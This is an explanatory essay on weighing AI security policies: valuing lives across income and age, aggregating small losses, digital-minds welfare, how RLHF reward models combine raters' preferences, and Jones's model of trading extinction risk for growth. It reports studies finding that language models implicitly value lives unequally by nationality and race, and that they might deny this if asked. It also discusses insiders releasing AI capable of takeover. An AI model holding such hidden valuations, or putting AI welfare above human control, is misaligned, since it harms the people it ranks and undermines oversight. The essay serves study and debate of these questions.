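Textbook cost-benefit analysis uses each person's own willingness to pay, so it values protecting the rich 40-year-old about 17 times as highly as protecting the poor one. The utilitarian sum also favours the rich person, but only by about two to one, because each extra year of a richer life contains more welfare. Strong priority for the worse off favours the poor person. Cost-benefit analysis is the only method in the table for which the acceptable cost does not depend on who pays it.

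The single average value that government agencies use removes the bias towards protecting the rich, but it can hurt poor people who have to pay for their own protection. Suppose a policy lowers only the poorest group's risk, by 5 in 100,000. Each of them values that reduction at about $77, but officials using the average value would count it as $457. They could therefore approve the policy even if it charged each of them $400.

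The average value also ignores age, as Adler explains on OUPblog. In a utilitarian sum, protecting a 20-year-old on a middle income is worth 2.5 times as much as protecting a 60-year-old on a middle income. Giving strong priority to the worse off raises the ratio to almost nine to one, because someone who dies at 20 has had much less of a life.

Prioritarianism may disappoint someone who adopts it to protect hospital patients from cyberattacks. Adler added a group of frail people who were twice as likely to die in any year, and under both prioritarian rules, protecting them was worth slightly less than protecting healthy people of the same age and income. Frail people get extra priority because they are worse off, but surviving this year gives them fewer further years on average, and this smaller benefit outweighs the extra priority. However, the model assumes that everyone has the same preferences,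 and it leaves out the pain and fear that an attack would cause.

### Many small losses against a few deaths

Prioritarianism gives a grave loss more weight, but enough small losses can still outweigh it. Suppose a filter wastes one minute a week for each of 100 million users. That adds up to about 9,900 years of wasted time annually. If a wasted minute were as bad as a minute cut from someone's life, the filter would have to save about 250 people a year, each with 40 years left to live, to justify the wasted time.

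The philosopher T. M. Scanlon objected to this kind of addition with a case quoted in full in *Philosophers and the World Cup* (Bertram, 2006). Equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station, and he is receiving extremely painful shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. His injury won't get worse if the rescuers wait an hour for the match to end. If enough people are watching, utilitarian addition implies that the rescuers should wait.

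Scanlon thinks Jones should be rescued at once. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that people should follow principles that no one could reasonably reject, and that each person may object to a principle only because of what it does to individuals. No viewer loses more than fifteen minutes of football, and the viewers cannot pool their complaints. Bertram, writing during the 2006 World Cup, doubted that most people would agree with Scanlon about Jones.

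Refusing to add losses across people also has problems. In a case from the philosopher John Taurek, five swimmers are trapped on one rock and one on another, and a lifeguard can reach only one rock before the tide comes in. All six have equally strong complaints, so it seems that the lifeguard should toss a coin. Scanlon's defenders can answer that the lone swimmer's claim cancels one of the five, which leaves four claims unopposed. That answer doesn't help when the harms are slightly unequal. If one person faces a hundred years of agony and a million others face a hundred years minus a day, comparing complaints one at a time favours sparing the one person.

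Parfit thought prioritarianism could explain cases like Jones's without a ban on adding people's losses together. Suppose Blue faces 100 days of pain and many other people face 10 days each. Most people would spare Blue rather than the others. Now suppose everyone faces 100 days, and a doctor can either spare Blue all of them or spare everyone, including Blue, 10 days each. Blue still has the largest individual complaint, but Parfit thought it clearly wrong to favour Blue here. On his view, Blue had a special claim in the first case because Blue would have been so much worse off than the others.

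### Adding only comparable harms

Many philosophers want a middle position. *On Limited Aggregation* (Tomlin 2017) gives the example that many people would let one person die to save a large enough number from paralysis, but not to prevent any number of mild headaches. Scanlon himself allows numbers to count when the smaller harm is serious enough to be "relevant" to the larger one.

In *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, Voorhoeve (2014) proposes a rule for deciding which claims to add up. A person's claim is stronger the more she stands to gain and the worse off she is to begin with. The decision-maker discards any claim that is too weak beside the strongest claim competing with it, then adds up the rest. *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize* (Voorhoeve, 2017) proposes that a claim is too weak to count if one could not sympathise with the person's wish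 to put it ahead of the strongest competing claim. For example, hardly anyone could sympathise with a user who put a minute of his time ahead of a patient's life, so the user's claim would not count.

Tomlin finds a problem when people on the same side have different claims. Suppose a rule counts a claim only if it is comparable to the strongest claim on the other side, and the rule favours saving ten people from severe impairment over saving one from death. Then equal numbers of people facing mild impairment join each side. Mild impairment is comparable to severe impairment but not to death, so the newcomers beside the dying person count and those beside the ten don't. With enough newcomers, the decision would change, although both sides gained the same claims.

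Measuring every claim against the strongest one on either side doesn't solve this. Under that rule, a hundred mildly impaired people would outweigh one severely impaired person. But if a dying person joined each side, the hundred would no longer count, and the severely impaired person's side would win. Joe Horton has called a related problem a fatal dilemma for views that limit adding, and Hart's *Limited Aggregation’s Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* defends those views.

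Misuse filters impose both small and large losses. Most users lose a minute, but a biologist may lose months of work, and a clinic's only technician may lose the tool she needed to stop an attack. A developer that dismissed all these losses as trivial would overlook some that are comparable to the harms the filter is meant to prevent.

Defenders of adding small losses also point out that everyday safety policy accepts some deaths for the sake of convenience. A limit of 20 miles an hour on every road would prevent many deaths, but few people want one because it would delay millions of drivers. If small losses could never together outweigh a death, governments would have to impose that limit.

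Opponents can answer that each driver is comparing his own small risk with his own delay. Someone who would pay $12 to remove a 1 in a million risk of death might reasonably refuse a filter that removed it but caused inconvenience he would pay $15 to avoid. If 50 million people refused for that reason, about 50 of them would die, yet each would have made a sensible choice for himself. Jones's viewers risk nothing themselves. An AI attack is like the road case because nobody knows beforehand who the victims will be, but it is also like Jones's case because many victims may never have used the model.

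Limits on adding small losses can even count against a filter. Tomlin cites Michael Otsuka's view that many people's small risks of death should not add up to outweigh one person's certain and serious harm. If a filter protected millions from a tiny risk but was certain to delay one identifiable patient's treatment until it was too late, this view would favour the patient.

### Utility monsters and the welfare of AI systems

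Robert Nozick imagined a utility monster, a being that gains far more from any sacrifice other people make for it than they lose. Maximizing total utility seems to require everyone to give the monster everything they have, which Nozick thought unacceptable.

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that AI could create such beings, which they call super-beneficiaries. On the happiness account of welfare, a conscious AI system might feel pleasures that last longer or are more intense than any human's. On the preference account, it might want something trivially easy to provide, such as the existence of at least fourteen stars. On the objective list account, it might surpass people in knowledge or friendship. Digital minds might also think thousands of times faster than people and need far fewer resources. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month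 could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 months of digital life.

Giving priority to the worse off protects people from a single utility monster only if that priority is strong. Suppose a person and an AI system divide a fixed stock of resources, and the AI system gets 100 times as much welfare from each unit. The table shows the person's share under each rule, first with one such system and then with a million copies.

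| Rule | Person's share, one AI system | Person's share, a million copies |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | 0% | 0% |
| Square root | 1% | 0.000001% |
| Logarithm (γ = 1) | 50% | 0.0001% |
| γ = 2 | 91% | 0.001% |
| Maximin | 99% | 0.01% |

The number of copies matters far more than how much each one gains. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* makes a related criticism, that Shulman and Bostrom conflate one being who outweighs humans with many beings who do so collectively. The second problem can arise without utility monsters, since ordinary digital minds with human-like welfare could outnumber people. It would also trouble people who aren't utilitarians, because a government that paid every mind the same basic income could run out of money if minds could copy themselves.

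Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise that gives digital minds 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. A utilitarian would find this almost as good as giving digital minds everything. If AI made the world many orders of magnitude richer, they think, humans might also find the compromise more than 90% as good as keeping everything for themselves.

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, attacked this way of thinking in AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (9 September 2026). He argues that many people at AI companies lean towards maximising total welfare, and that this goal could recommend replacing humanity with happier AI systems. He thinks these people could be dangerous even if they don't want extinction. If the public voted to keep humans in control, some of them might still release AI systems that could take over, because they thought the possible gain in welfare was worth the risk.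 He calls their influence an "insider threat". In his view, the 0.01% compromise shows whom they would choose if they could not save both.

As evidence of what these people would do, he cites one researcher's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals accept human extinction because they believe AI will be morally superior. He also lists links between AI companies and effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing as much good as possible. Neither shows how anyone would act in such a crisis. Even so, *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a post written for effective altruists, calls the article well-informed and says its readers need to be ready to answer it.

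One answer is that utilitarians have good reason to prevent a takeover, because an AI system that escaped human control might pursue goals unrelated to welfare and might not be conscious. Another is that people may have no duty to create new beings just because those beings would be happy. This second answer removes the case for building super-beneficiaries but doesn't settle how to treat any that already exist.

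Hendrycks would instead weight each person's welfare by how closely they are connected to the decision-maker, a theory he calls Eigenism. This protects humanity from distant AI systems, but it would let an American developer give less weight to a patient in Manila than to its own customers. Some AI systems might be closer to their users than most strangers are.

The doubts about comparing people's utility are stronger for an AI system. It has no human brain to compare with a patient's, and its words are weak evidence of suffering because it learned them from people. Anyone who says an AI system wants something a thousand times more than a person does must also have chosen a common scale for the two. Shulman and Bostrom note that a scale giving every agent an equal say would mostly rule out such extreme claims, but it might give a thermostat as much say as a person.

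Doubt alone doesn't defeat the argument for a sacrifice. If there is a 1% chance that an AI system would gain 10,000 units for each unit people lose, the expected gain is still 100 units for each unit lost. But nobody has good grounds for either number, or for ruling out AI systems that would suffer just as intensely. People who gave up their lives or their control over the future could not get them back if the estimate proved wrong. That is a strong reason to refuse a large sacrifice, but a much weaker reason to refuse precautions that require only small sacrifices, such as avoiding designs that might produce intense suffering, which Shulman and Bostrom also favour.

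## How model training combines the preferences of different people

A misuse filter catches only some risky requests. If someone asks about a flaw in a hospital's software and the filter lets the question through, the model may answer in full, leave out the dangerous details or refuse. The response depends largely on the model's training on human ratings. The raters often disagree, so the developer has to combine their preferences, whether or not it sees training that way.

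### How raters' choices become a score

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) survey what voting theory implies about it in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. The developer first shows a rater two answers to the same question and records which one the rater prefers. After collecting many such choices from many raters, it trains a second model, called a reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts them. The widely used Bradley-Terry formula puts the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at

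1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A)).

When two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater will choose either one is 50%. A lead of 1 point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of 4 points raises it to 98%. The developer adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. It then trains the original model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

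The formula gives an answer the same score no matter who judges it. If 70 of 100 raters choose a full answer and 30 choose a refusal, the formula treats all 100 as sharing one opinion and sometimes making mistakes. That may be accurate for people checking a sum, but raters who disagree about the hospital question may want different things, and then the score is a compromise between them.

The last step can turn a narrow lead into an almost complete victory. In an idealised version of training, the model ends up producing each answer with a probability proportional to

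original probability × e^(β × score),

where β sets how hard training pushes towards high scores. Suppose the model was equally likely to answer in full or refuse, and the full answer scores 0.07 higher. The model will then answer in full about 67% of the time if β is 10, and about 97% of the time if β is 50.

### The Borda count inside a reward model

Suppose raters compare three answers to the hospital question. The full answer explains how to exploit the flaw, the partial answer explains only how to repair it, and the third is a refusal. 60% of raters rank the full answer first, the partial answer second and the refusal last. The other 40% rank the partial answer first, the refusal second and the full answer last. The table shows how often raters prefer each answer to the others.

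| Answer | Against full | Against partial | Against refusal | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Partial | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

An answer's Borda score is its chance of beating a randomly drawn alternative. Ranking answers by this score gives the same order as the Borda count. Halpern and colleagues show that the Bradley-Terry fit also ranks answers in this order if there are enough comparisons and the reward model can give each answer any score. If the fitted scores predicted that an answer would win less often than it does, raising its score would improve the fit. At the best fit, each answer's predicted win rate must therefore equal its actual win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so answers that win more often have higher scores. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the equation that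 sets predicted win rates equal to actual ones in 1929, in a paper on tournament results.

The Borda count ranks the partial answer first here, although 60% of raters prefer the full answer. It favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that divide them. Critics complain that it rewards bland answers, which may be what a developer wants when the alternative explains how to attack a hospital.

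However, small decisions about the data can reverse this result. Many developers replace the raters' choices on each pair with the majority's choice before they fit the scores. The reward model then ranks answers by how many of these pairwise comparisons they win, and the full answer wins both of its comparisons.

Near-duplicate answers also affect Borda scores, and language models often write the same answer in slightly different words. If the pool contains four wordings of the full answer that raters like equally, each has a Borda score of 54%, and the partial answer's score falls to 52%. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates, but the developer still has to decide how to measure how similar two answers are.

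A real reward model has to score answers that nobody has rated, so it relies on features that answers share, and changing one answer's score changes others. As a result, it can violate the Pareto principle, which a model free to give each answer any score would respect. As an extreme case, if the score depends only on how detailed an answer is, and raters usually prefer more detail, the score will rise with detail. The reward model will then rank an answer that includes the hospital's password above the same answer without it, even if every rater wanted to leave the password out.

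The survey reports a proof that such reversals can happen under many fitting formulas, including Bradley-Terry, when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. Later work extended the result to richer models. Raters rarely agree perfectly, but if a method can reverse a preference that all raters share, it can presumably also reverse one that 95% of them share.

### A minority with more at stake

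The next example allows only two answers to the hospital question, a full answer and a refusal. Most raters would find the full answer mildly useful, but a minority would be in danger if attackers got it.

| Raters | Share | Utility of full answer minus utility of refusal | Chance of choosing the full answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| In favour | 70% | +1 | 73.1% |
| Against | 30% | −4 | 1.8% |
| Average | | −0.5 | 51.7% |

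The full answer wins 51.7% of comparisons, so the reward model gives it the higher score. But its average utility is 0.5 lower than the refusal's (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5), so a utilitarian would train the model to refuse.

Now suppose that everyone instead favours the full answer by 0.07. Each rater would then choose it 51.7% of the time. A developer that collects one choice from each rater would get the same data from both populations, however many raters it hired, although refusing is better for the first population and answering is better for the second.

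*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) generalizes this example. However large the minority's stake became, the full answer would still win at least 51.2% of comparisons, because a rater who already rejects it 98% of the time can reject it only slightly more often.

They also show that the standard fit gives less weight to people with firm preferences. When the differences between answers follow a bell curve, the fit weights each person by the average variance of their choices, which is p × (1 − p) for someone who picks an answer with probability p. This variance is about 0.197 for a rater in the majority above and 0.018 for one in the minority. The result doesn't strictly apply to a single pair of answers, but it suggests how a mild preference could count about 11 times as much as a strong one.

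These utilities assume that two people who choose equally consistently have the same amount at stake. Any rater who picks the full answer 73% of the time counts as gaining 1 unit from it. This is another kind of normalisation, and it can mislead in the same way. A tired rater who clicks carelessly will seem not to care which answer she gets, even if she depends on the hospital.

### The limits of one comparison per rater

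Halpern and colleagues report bounds on how much welfare a developer can lose by relying on such data. They put each rater's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and use η to represent how consistently raters choose the answer they prefer. They measure the loss by dividing the highest average utility that any way of answering could achieve by the average utility of the answers chosen. The bounds describe the worst case that fits the data.

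Without the penalty for straying, the ratio of possible to achieved welfare under the standard method can reach at least about η, and it grows no faster than η². No method that uses one anonymous comparison per rater can guarantee a ratio below about η ÷ 2. If η is 20, a rater chooses an answer that is better by 0.1 about 88% of the time. The standard method might then achieve only a twentieth of the possible welfare, and even the best such method might achieve only a tenth. The bounds are accurate only when η is large, and the worst cases may be rare.

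More consistent raters can lead to larger losses because developers can recognise a weak preference only if people sometimes choose against it. If people always choose the answer they prefer, their choices show which answer that is, but not how strongly they prefer it.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves the η ÷ 2 bound. It looks for the way of answering that has the best chance of being preferred to its strongest alternative, without using scores. If majority preferences form a cycle, it mixes several answers. Suppose raters were divided over three answers as the 100 people in the running example were over open release, filtered release and restricted access. The model would then give the three answers 60%, 10% and 30% of the time, respectively.

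Mixing answers is a sensible compromise on matters of taste, but it works badly for dangerous information because an attacker can ask again. If a model gives the full answer only a tenth of the time, someone who asks 20 times has an 88% chance of getting it.

A second comparison from each rater gives the developer information that single comparisons can't, however many raters there are. Suppose the developer asks everyone the hospital question twice, and raters don't simply repeat their first answer. About 71% of raters in the divided population would make the same choice both times, compared with about 50% in the population where everyone slightly favours the full answer, so the developer could tell the two populations apart.

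Repeating one question wouldn't show exactly how strong the minority's preference is. But according to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per rater can reveal the whole distribution of preferences if people's tastes depend fairly simply on the features of answers. The developer could then apply any social welfare function, including one that gives priority to the worse off. Asking raters to pick the best of three answers can also work, and the time they take to choose may show how strongly they feel.

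In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation with Human Values*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked each participant about 40 questions on what a transplant system should achieve overall. They combined the answers into one utility function and designed an allocation policy to maximise it. Measured by that function, their policy achieved 95% of the best result possible with hindsight, compared with 66% for current American policy. Their policy should score well on the function it was designed to maximise, but the study does show that people can answer enough questions for researchers to estimate their individual trade-offs.

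### Following the majority's direction

Aouad and colleagues propose a fix that needs no extra questions. The standard method fits scores to how often each answer wins. Their sign estimator instead picks scores that rank the rater's chosen answer higher in as many comparisons as possible, so the size of a majority matters less.

The sign estimator recovers the right ranking if people's tastes are symmetric around the average, meaning that for every person who likes an answer more than average, another likes it less by the same amount. A majority then prefers an answer exactly when its average utility is higher. The hospital example breaks this assumption because the opponents are few and have much more at stake, so the sign estimator would also choose the full answer.

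Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one answer over the other in each of 43,834 pairs. The sign estimator reduced the angle between the estimated preferences and the true average from 63° to 41°, where 0° is a perfect match. It also reduced disagreement with the population's true preferences from 12% of pairs to 8%.

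The simulated preferences weren't perfectly symmetric, so the method can tolerate some departure from its assumption of symmetry. But the questions came from a dataset about helpfulness, and one language model simulated all 200 people. Preferences are likely to be much more lopsided when an answer endangers a few people and slightly helps everyone else.

### Capping harm and discouraging exaggeration

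In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) keep track of who made each choice and estimate each rater's preferences separately, assuming that utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features. They can then calculate how much each person gains or loses from a model's behaviour, compared with a model that picks between answers at random.

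Once a developer has these figures, it can maximise the utilitarian sum while keeping every person's utility, or every group's average utility, above a chosen floor. This has the same effect as giving extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below the floor. If the developer sets the floor as high as possible for the person the model serves worst, the rule becomes a version of maximin.

In the hospital example, the outcome depends heavily on where the developer sets the floor. If the model always refuses, each rater in the majority loses 0.5 and each rater in the minority gains 2 compared with a coin toss between the two answers, for an average gain of 0.25. If the developer sets the floor so that nobody loses more than 0.25, the model has to answer in full at least a quarter of the time, and the average gain falls to 0.125. This floor protects people with a mild complaint at the expense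 of people in danger. A real model answers many questions, so it could compensate the majority on others. The coin toss is also a strange baseline for a security question, since it gives the attacker the full answer half the time.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested their rules on choices about kidney allocation, charitable food distribution, trolley problems and answers from language models. The language model dataset, Community Alignment, covered 2,387 people. Both standard training and maximising the sum left some of them worse off than random answers would have. The cap prevented losses beyond the floor, and most of its downside came from accommodating a small number of people.

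The cap depends on what people report, so someone could gain influence by overstating a loss. Standard training can also reward exaggeration. In the hospital example, if raters in the majority exaggerated their preference by always choosing the full answer, its win rate would rise from 51.7% to 70.5%. The minority could do little in response, because it already chooses the refusal almost every time.

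A rule for combining preferences is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a family of such rules that count only which side each person takes on each question, so nobody gains by exaggerating. In the simplest one, the model answers each question as a randomly chosen person would want. A developer can train a single model that, on average, affects each person's welfare the same way this random choice would.

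The table shows how much of the maximum total welfare the lottery lost in each dataset. The majority margin is the average gap between the shares of people on the two sides of a question.

| Dataset | Average majority margin | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 66 points | 15.7% |
| Community Alignment | 60 points | 26.0% |
| Food distribution | 52 points | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 41 points | 41.8% |

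The lottery lost more welfare where people were more evenly divided. In theory, it can lose nearly all of the possible welfare when a few people care intensely about something and most others mildly want the opposite. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not find that pattern in their four datasets, but the hospital example does fit it. In that example, the lottery would give the full answer 70% of the time, which produces lower average utility than a coin toss would.

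The paper acknowledges that its guarantees depend on the chosen features and on knowing roughly which questions users will ask. In its tests with more complicated preferences, ignoring the complications reduced welfare by at most 4% in any dataset. Another weakness is its justification for maximising average utility. Like *The Sign Estimator*, the paper cites Harsanyi's theorem, but Harsanyi's utilities come from choices between gambles, while the utilities in both papers come from how consistently people choose between answers.

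### Whose ratings count

These methods count only the preferences of the people who rate answers. The interests of a hospital patient who has never used the model affect training only if the raters consider them.

The choice of raters matters because groups judge safety differently. *DICES Dataset* (2023) presents chatbot conversations that were each rated for safety by many people. It records the raters' race or ethnicity, age and gender, and keeps the full spread of ratings for each group instead of a single verdict. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) describes the DICES raters as demographically balanced and lists the dataset's five subjects as harm, bias, misinformation, politics and violations of safety policy. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) introduced DIVE, a similar dataset for models that turn text into pictures, and also found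 that groups gave different safety ratings. The study couldn't separate reactions to the pictures from reactions to the text prompts.

Suppose 60% of one group and 30% of another call an answer safe. If 80% of the raters come from the first group, 54% of all raters call it safe. If the groups are equal in size, 45% do. A developer that follows the majority would therefore train the model differently depending on whom it hired, even if every rater was careful and honest.

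Keeping each group's ratings separate shows that the groups disagree but not why. One group may face more danger from the answer, or it may use the word "unsafe" more freely, much as some people avoid the ends of a happiness scale. A developer would want to give extra weight to the first kind of difference and correct for the second.

Some researchers propose training several reward models, or adapting the model to each user, to avoid choosing between groups. This works when an answer affects only the person who asked. Either approach would make the hospital problem worse, because the people who most want the full answer would get it and the patients would still bear the risk.

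### The lives that language models choose

Researchers can also ask the trained model the questions. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, replying only "A" or "B". They repeated each question with the options in both orders and fitted a utility to each outcome with a formula similar to Bradley-Terry. The larger models chose more consistently, and in the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes were circular (the first preferred to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first).

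To infer how a model trades off lives, they varied the number of people saved in each country and fitted a curve,

utility of saving N people = a × ln(N) + b,

for each country. They then worked out how many people from one country gave the same utility as a given number from another. By this method, GPT-4o treated about 10 American lives as equal to 1 Japanese life. It also ranked American lives below Chinese ones and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones, although it might deny any such preference if someone asked it directly. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more similar values, and suspect that this comes from the overlapping text they learned from.

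The ratios are less certain than the rankings. If a is the same for two countries, the exchange rate between them is e^(difference in b ÷ a). If b differs by 1, the rate is about 10 when a is 0.43 and about 21 when a is 0.33. A model whose choices depend little on the number of people has a small a, so it will seem to value nationalities very unequally even if it only slightly favours one when the numbers are equal.

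Forcing a model to answer with one letter may also distort its choices. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), which studied investment decisions, found that such choices depended on where an option appeared and which other options were offered. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders, which removes a simple bias towards "A" but not the influence of the other options.

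*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) questions whether a single utility scale fits a model's preferences. If a model usually prefers X to Y and Y to Z, a single scale with random noise implies that it should prefer X to Z at least as reliably as it makes either of those choices. The models in the study broke this pattern more often than noise could explain, even when the wording and order of the questions stayed the same. This is compatible with finding few circular preferences, because a model can break the pattern without preferring Z to X.

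Later tests found large differences between models. A forum post, *frontier llm race sex exchange rates*, summarises a blogger's test of several models from 2025, which used a similar method. It covered race, sex, religion and immigration status but not nationality. Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers implied that saving a white person from a terminal illness was worth an eighth as much as saving a Black person, and GPT-5's implied that white people were worth a twentieth as much as others. Grok 4 Fast treated races and sexes almost equally. If these figures are even roughly right, two hospitals that used different models to rank patients could get very different lists.

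In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the original procedure on seven newer models. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, and 93.4% when the choices concerned lives in different countries. The consistency that Mazeika and colleagues found therefore also appears in these newer models.

The researchers then tested whether a model would work harder for an outcome it preferred. They asked models for essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations, and told them that if the work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Other language models judged the work without knowing which outcome had been offered. Work for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which was no better than chance. When the researchers just urged the models to do well, their work won 76.8% of the time, so the judges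 could recognise extra effort.

The result is good evidence against treating these rankings as goals that a model pursues in everything it does. It is weaker evidence about cases where the model's task is to choose between people. Zhou and Ackerman cite another study in which models' preferences did match the advice they gave about donations. A developer should therefore test a model on the decisions it will actually make, such as which hospital's security flaw to repair first, and check whether changing only the hospital's country changes the answer.

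Mazeika and colleagues propose retraining a model's utilities to match those of a citizens' assembly. In their trial, this reduced the model's political bias. The assembly was simulated, with member profiles drawn from US census data, so it did not represent people outside the US.

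## Weighing catastrophic AI risk against economic gains

Some AI security decisions affect everyone, because AI could make people much richer but might also kill them all. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, published in a journal in 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much of that risk would be worth taking. He built two small models to show what the answer depends on, not to settle whether the world should shut AI down.

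### When to stop

Suppose that in each year AI runs, it raises everyone's consumption by a fraction g, and humanity goes extinct with probability d. A person's consumption, c, is the value of the goods and services they use in a year. Living for a year at that level has utility u(c), and being dead has utility zero.

If AI runs for one more year, each person's consumption rises by g × c from then on. This adds g × c × u′(c) to their utility in every later year, where u′(c) is the utility of one more dollar. Against this, they have a probability d of losing the whole of u(c). Another year of AI is therefore worthwhile as long as

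d × u(c) < g × c × u′(c).

Dividing both sides by d × c × u′(c) gives

v(c) < g ÷ d, where v(c) = u(c) ÷ (c × u′(c)).

The quantity v(c) is the value of a year of life, as a multiple of a year's consumption. Population size and the weight on future years make no difference because they multiply both sides equally.

Jones estimates v from the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people pay to avoid small risks of death. If the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left is valued at $10 million, each year is worth $250,000, about six times the average American's annual consumption of $40,000.

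If g is 10% and d is 1%, AI should run until v rises from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. This γ is the exponent from governments' distributional weights, not the γ in the prioritarian formula, which applied to welfare. In the table, c is 1 for the average American today.

| γ | v(c) | Consumption when AI stops | Years of AI | Total risk of extinction |
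|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + ln(c) | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 1.4 | 8.5 × c^0.4 − 2.5 | 2.6 times today's | 9.6 | 9% |
| 2 | 7c − 1 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

The row for 1.4 applies Jones's formula to the exponent that the US Office of Management and Budget chose in 2023. The other rows are his. With a γ of 1, a one-in-three chance of extinction is worth taking for a two-in-three chance of being 55 times as rich. With a γ of 2, the utility of a year is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and can never reach 7, so people soon have little to gain from getting richer.

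If the yearly risk d is 2%, g ÷ d is 5. That is less than v, which is already 6, so AI should stop at once under every γ in the table. Stopping at once becomes the right choice when the yearly risk rises above about 1.7%, and Jones says his two values for the risk are "completely made up".

The evidence on γ is also mixed. Lashkari points out in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* that the value of a statistical life rises by about 0.5% to 1% for each 1% rise in income, which implies a γ of only 0.3 to 0.8 in Jones's model. With a γ that low, v falls as people get richer, so at a yearly risk of 1% there would never be a reason to stop running AI, even as extinction became almost certain. Hardly anyone would accept that for a tiny chance of immense wealth. People's choices between slightly safer and slightly better-paid jobs may reveal very little about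 how much they would value being 55 times as rich.

### When AI also saves lives

In Jones's second model, society decides once whether to adopt AI, and everyone faces the whole risk of extinction immediately. The table shows the highest risk worth taking in two cases, one where AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year and one where it makes consumption infinite. In the columns headed "fewer deaths", AI also cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years.

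| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, fewer deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, fewer deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

With a γ of 2, infinite consumption would raise yearly utility only from 6 to 7. That gain would justify a one-in-seven risk if people would otherwise never get richer. Ordinary growth would deliver part of it anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to 7.1%.

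Saving lives has a much larger effect than raising consumption in Jones's model, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. Jones discounts future years at 1% plus the death rate, so halving the death rate lowers the discount rate from 2% to 1.5%. A steady yearly benefit is worth a third more at the lower rate, which is enough on its own to justify a 25% risk of extinction.

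The comparison treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, give a reason to treat the two differently. Suppose the yearly risk of extinction is 0.5% and each person's yearly risk of dying from other causes is 1%. A selfish person should discount the future at about 1.5% a year, because either event would end her life. But someone who cares equally about every generation of a family, and expects births to replace deaths, should discount it at only 0.5%, because births can make up for individual deaths but not for extinction. If longer lives were offset by fewer births, they would not compensate such a person for a greater risk of extinction.

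### Rich and poor

Everyone in Jones's models has the same consumption. He notes that people in the poorest countries and Americans on low incomes would be more willing to risk their lives for much higher living standards, while rich people would be less willing. He does not say how to settle this disagreement.

The next table uses his formula with a γ of 2 to show how long people at different levels of consumption would want AI to run, assuming that it raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year.

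| Consumption relative to the US average | v | If d is 1% | If d is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 0.75 | 18.4 years | 12.3 years |
| Half | 2.5 | 11.5 years | 5.4 years |
| Average | 6 | 4.5 years | Stop at once |
| Twice | 13 | Stop at once | Stop at once |

If the yearly risk of extinction is 2%, the average American would stop at once, while someone living on half as much would continue for more than five years and accept a 10% chance of extinction. A developer can satisfy customers who disagree about filtering by selling them different models, but it can't satisfy both of these people because they share the same risk of extinction.

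Combining their interests again requires choosing between adding up money and adding up utility. Suppose half the population consumes half the average, the other half consumes one and a half times the average, and d is 2%. The table shows how another year of AI would affect one person from each group in each later year.

| | Poorer person | Richer person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in money | $2,000 | $6,000 | $8,000 |
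| Expected loss in money | $1,000 | $11,400 | $12,400 |
| Gain in utility | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| Expected loss in utility | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

An analyst who adds up money should stop AI, and so should one who considers only a person with average consumption. A utilitarian who gives both people the same utility function should continue, because extra consumption matters much more to the poorer person. Using an average person can therefore hide a disagreement between the two people and also give the opposite answer to summing their utilities.

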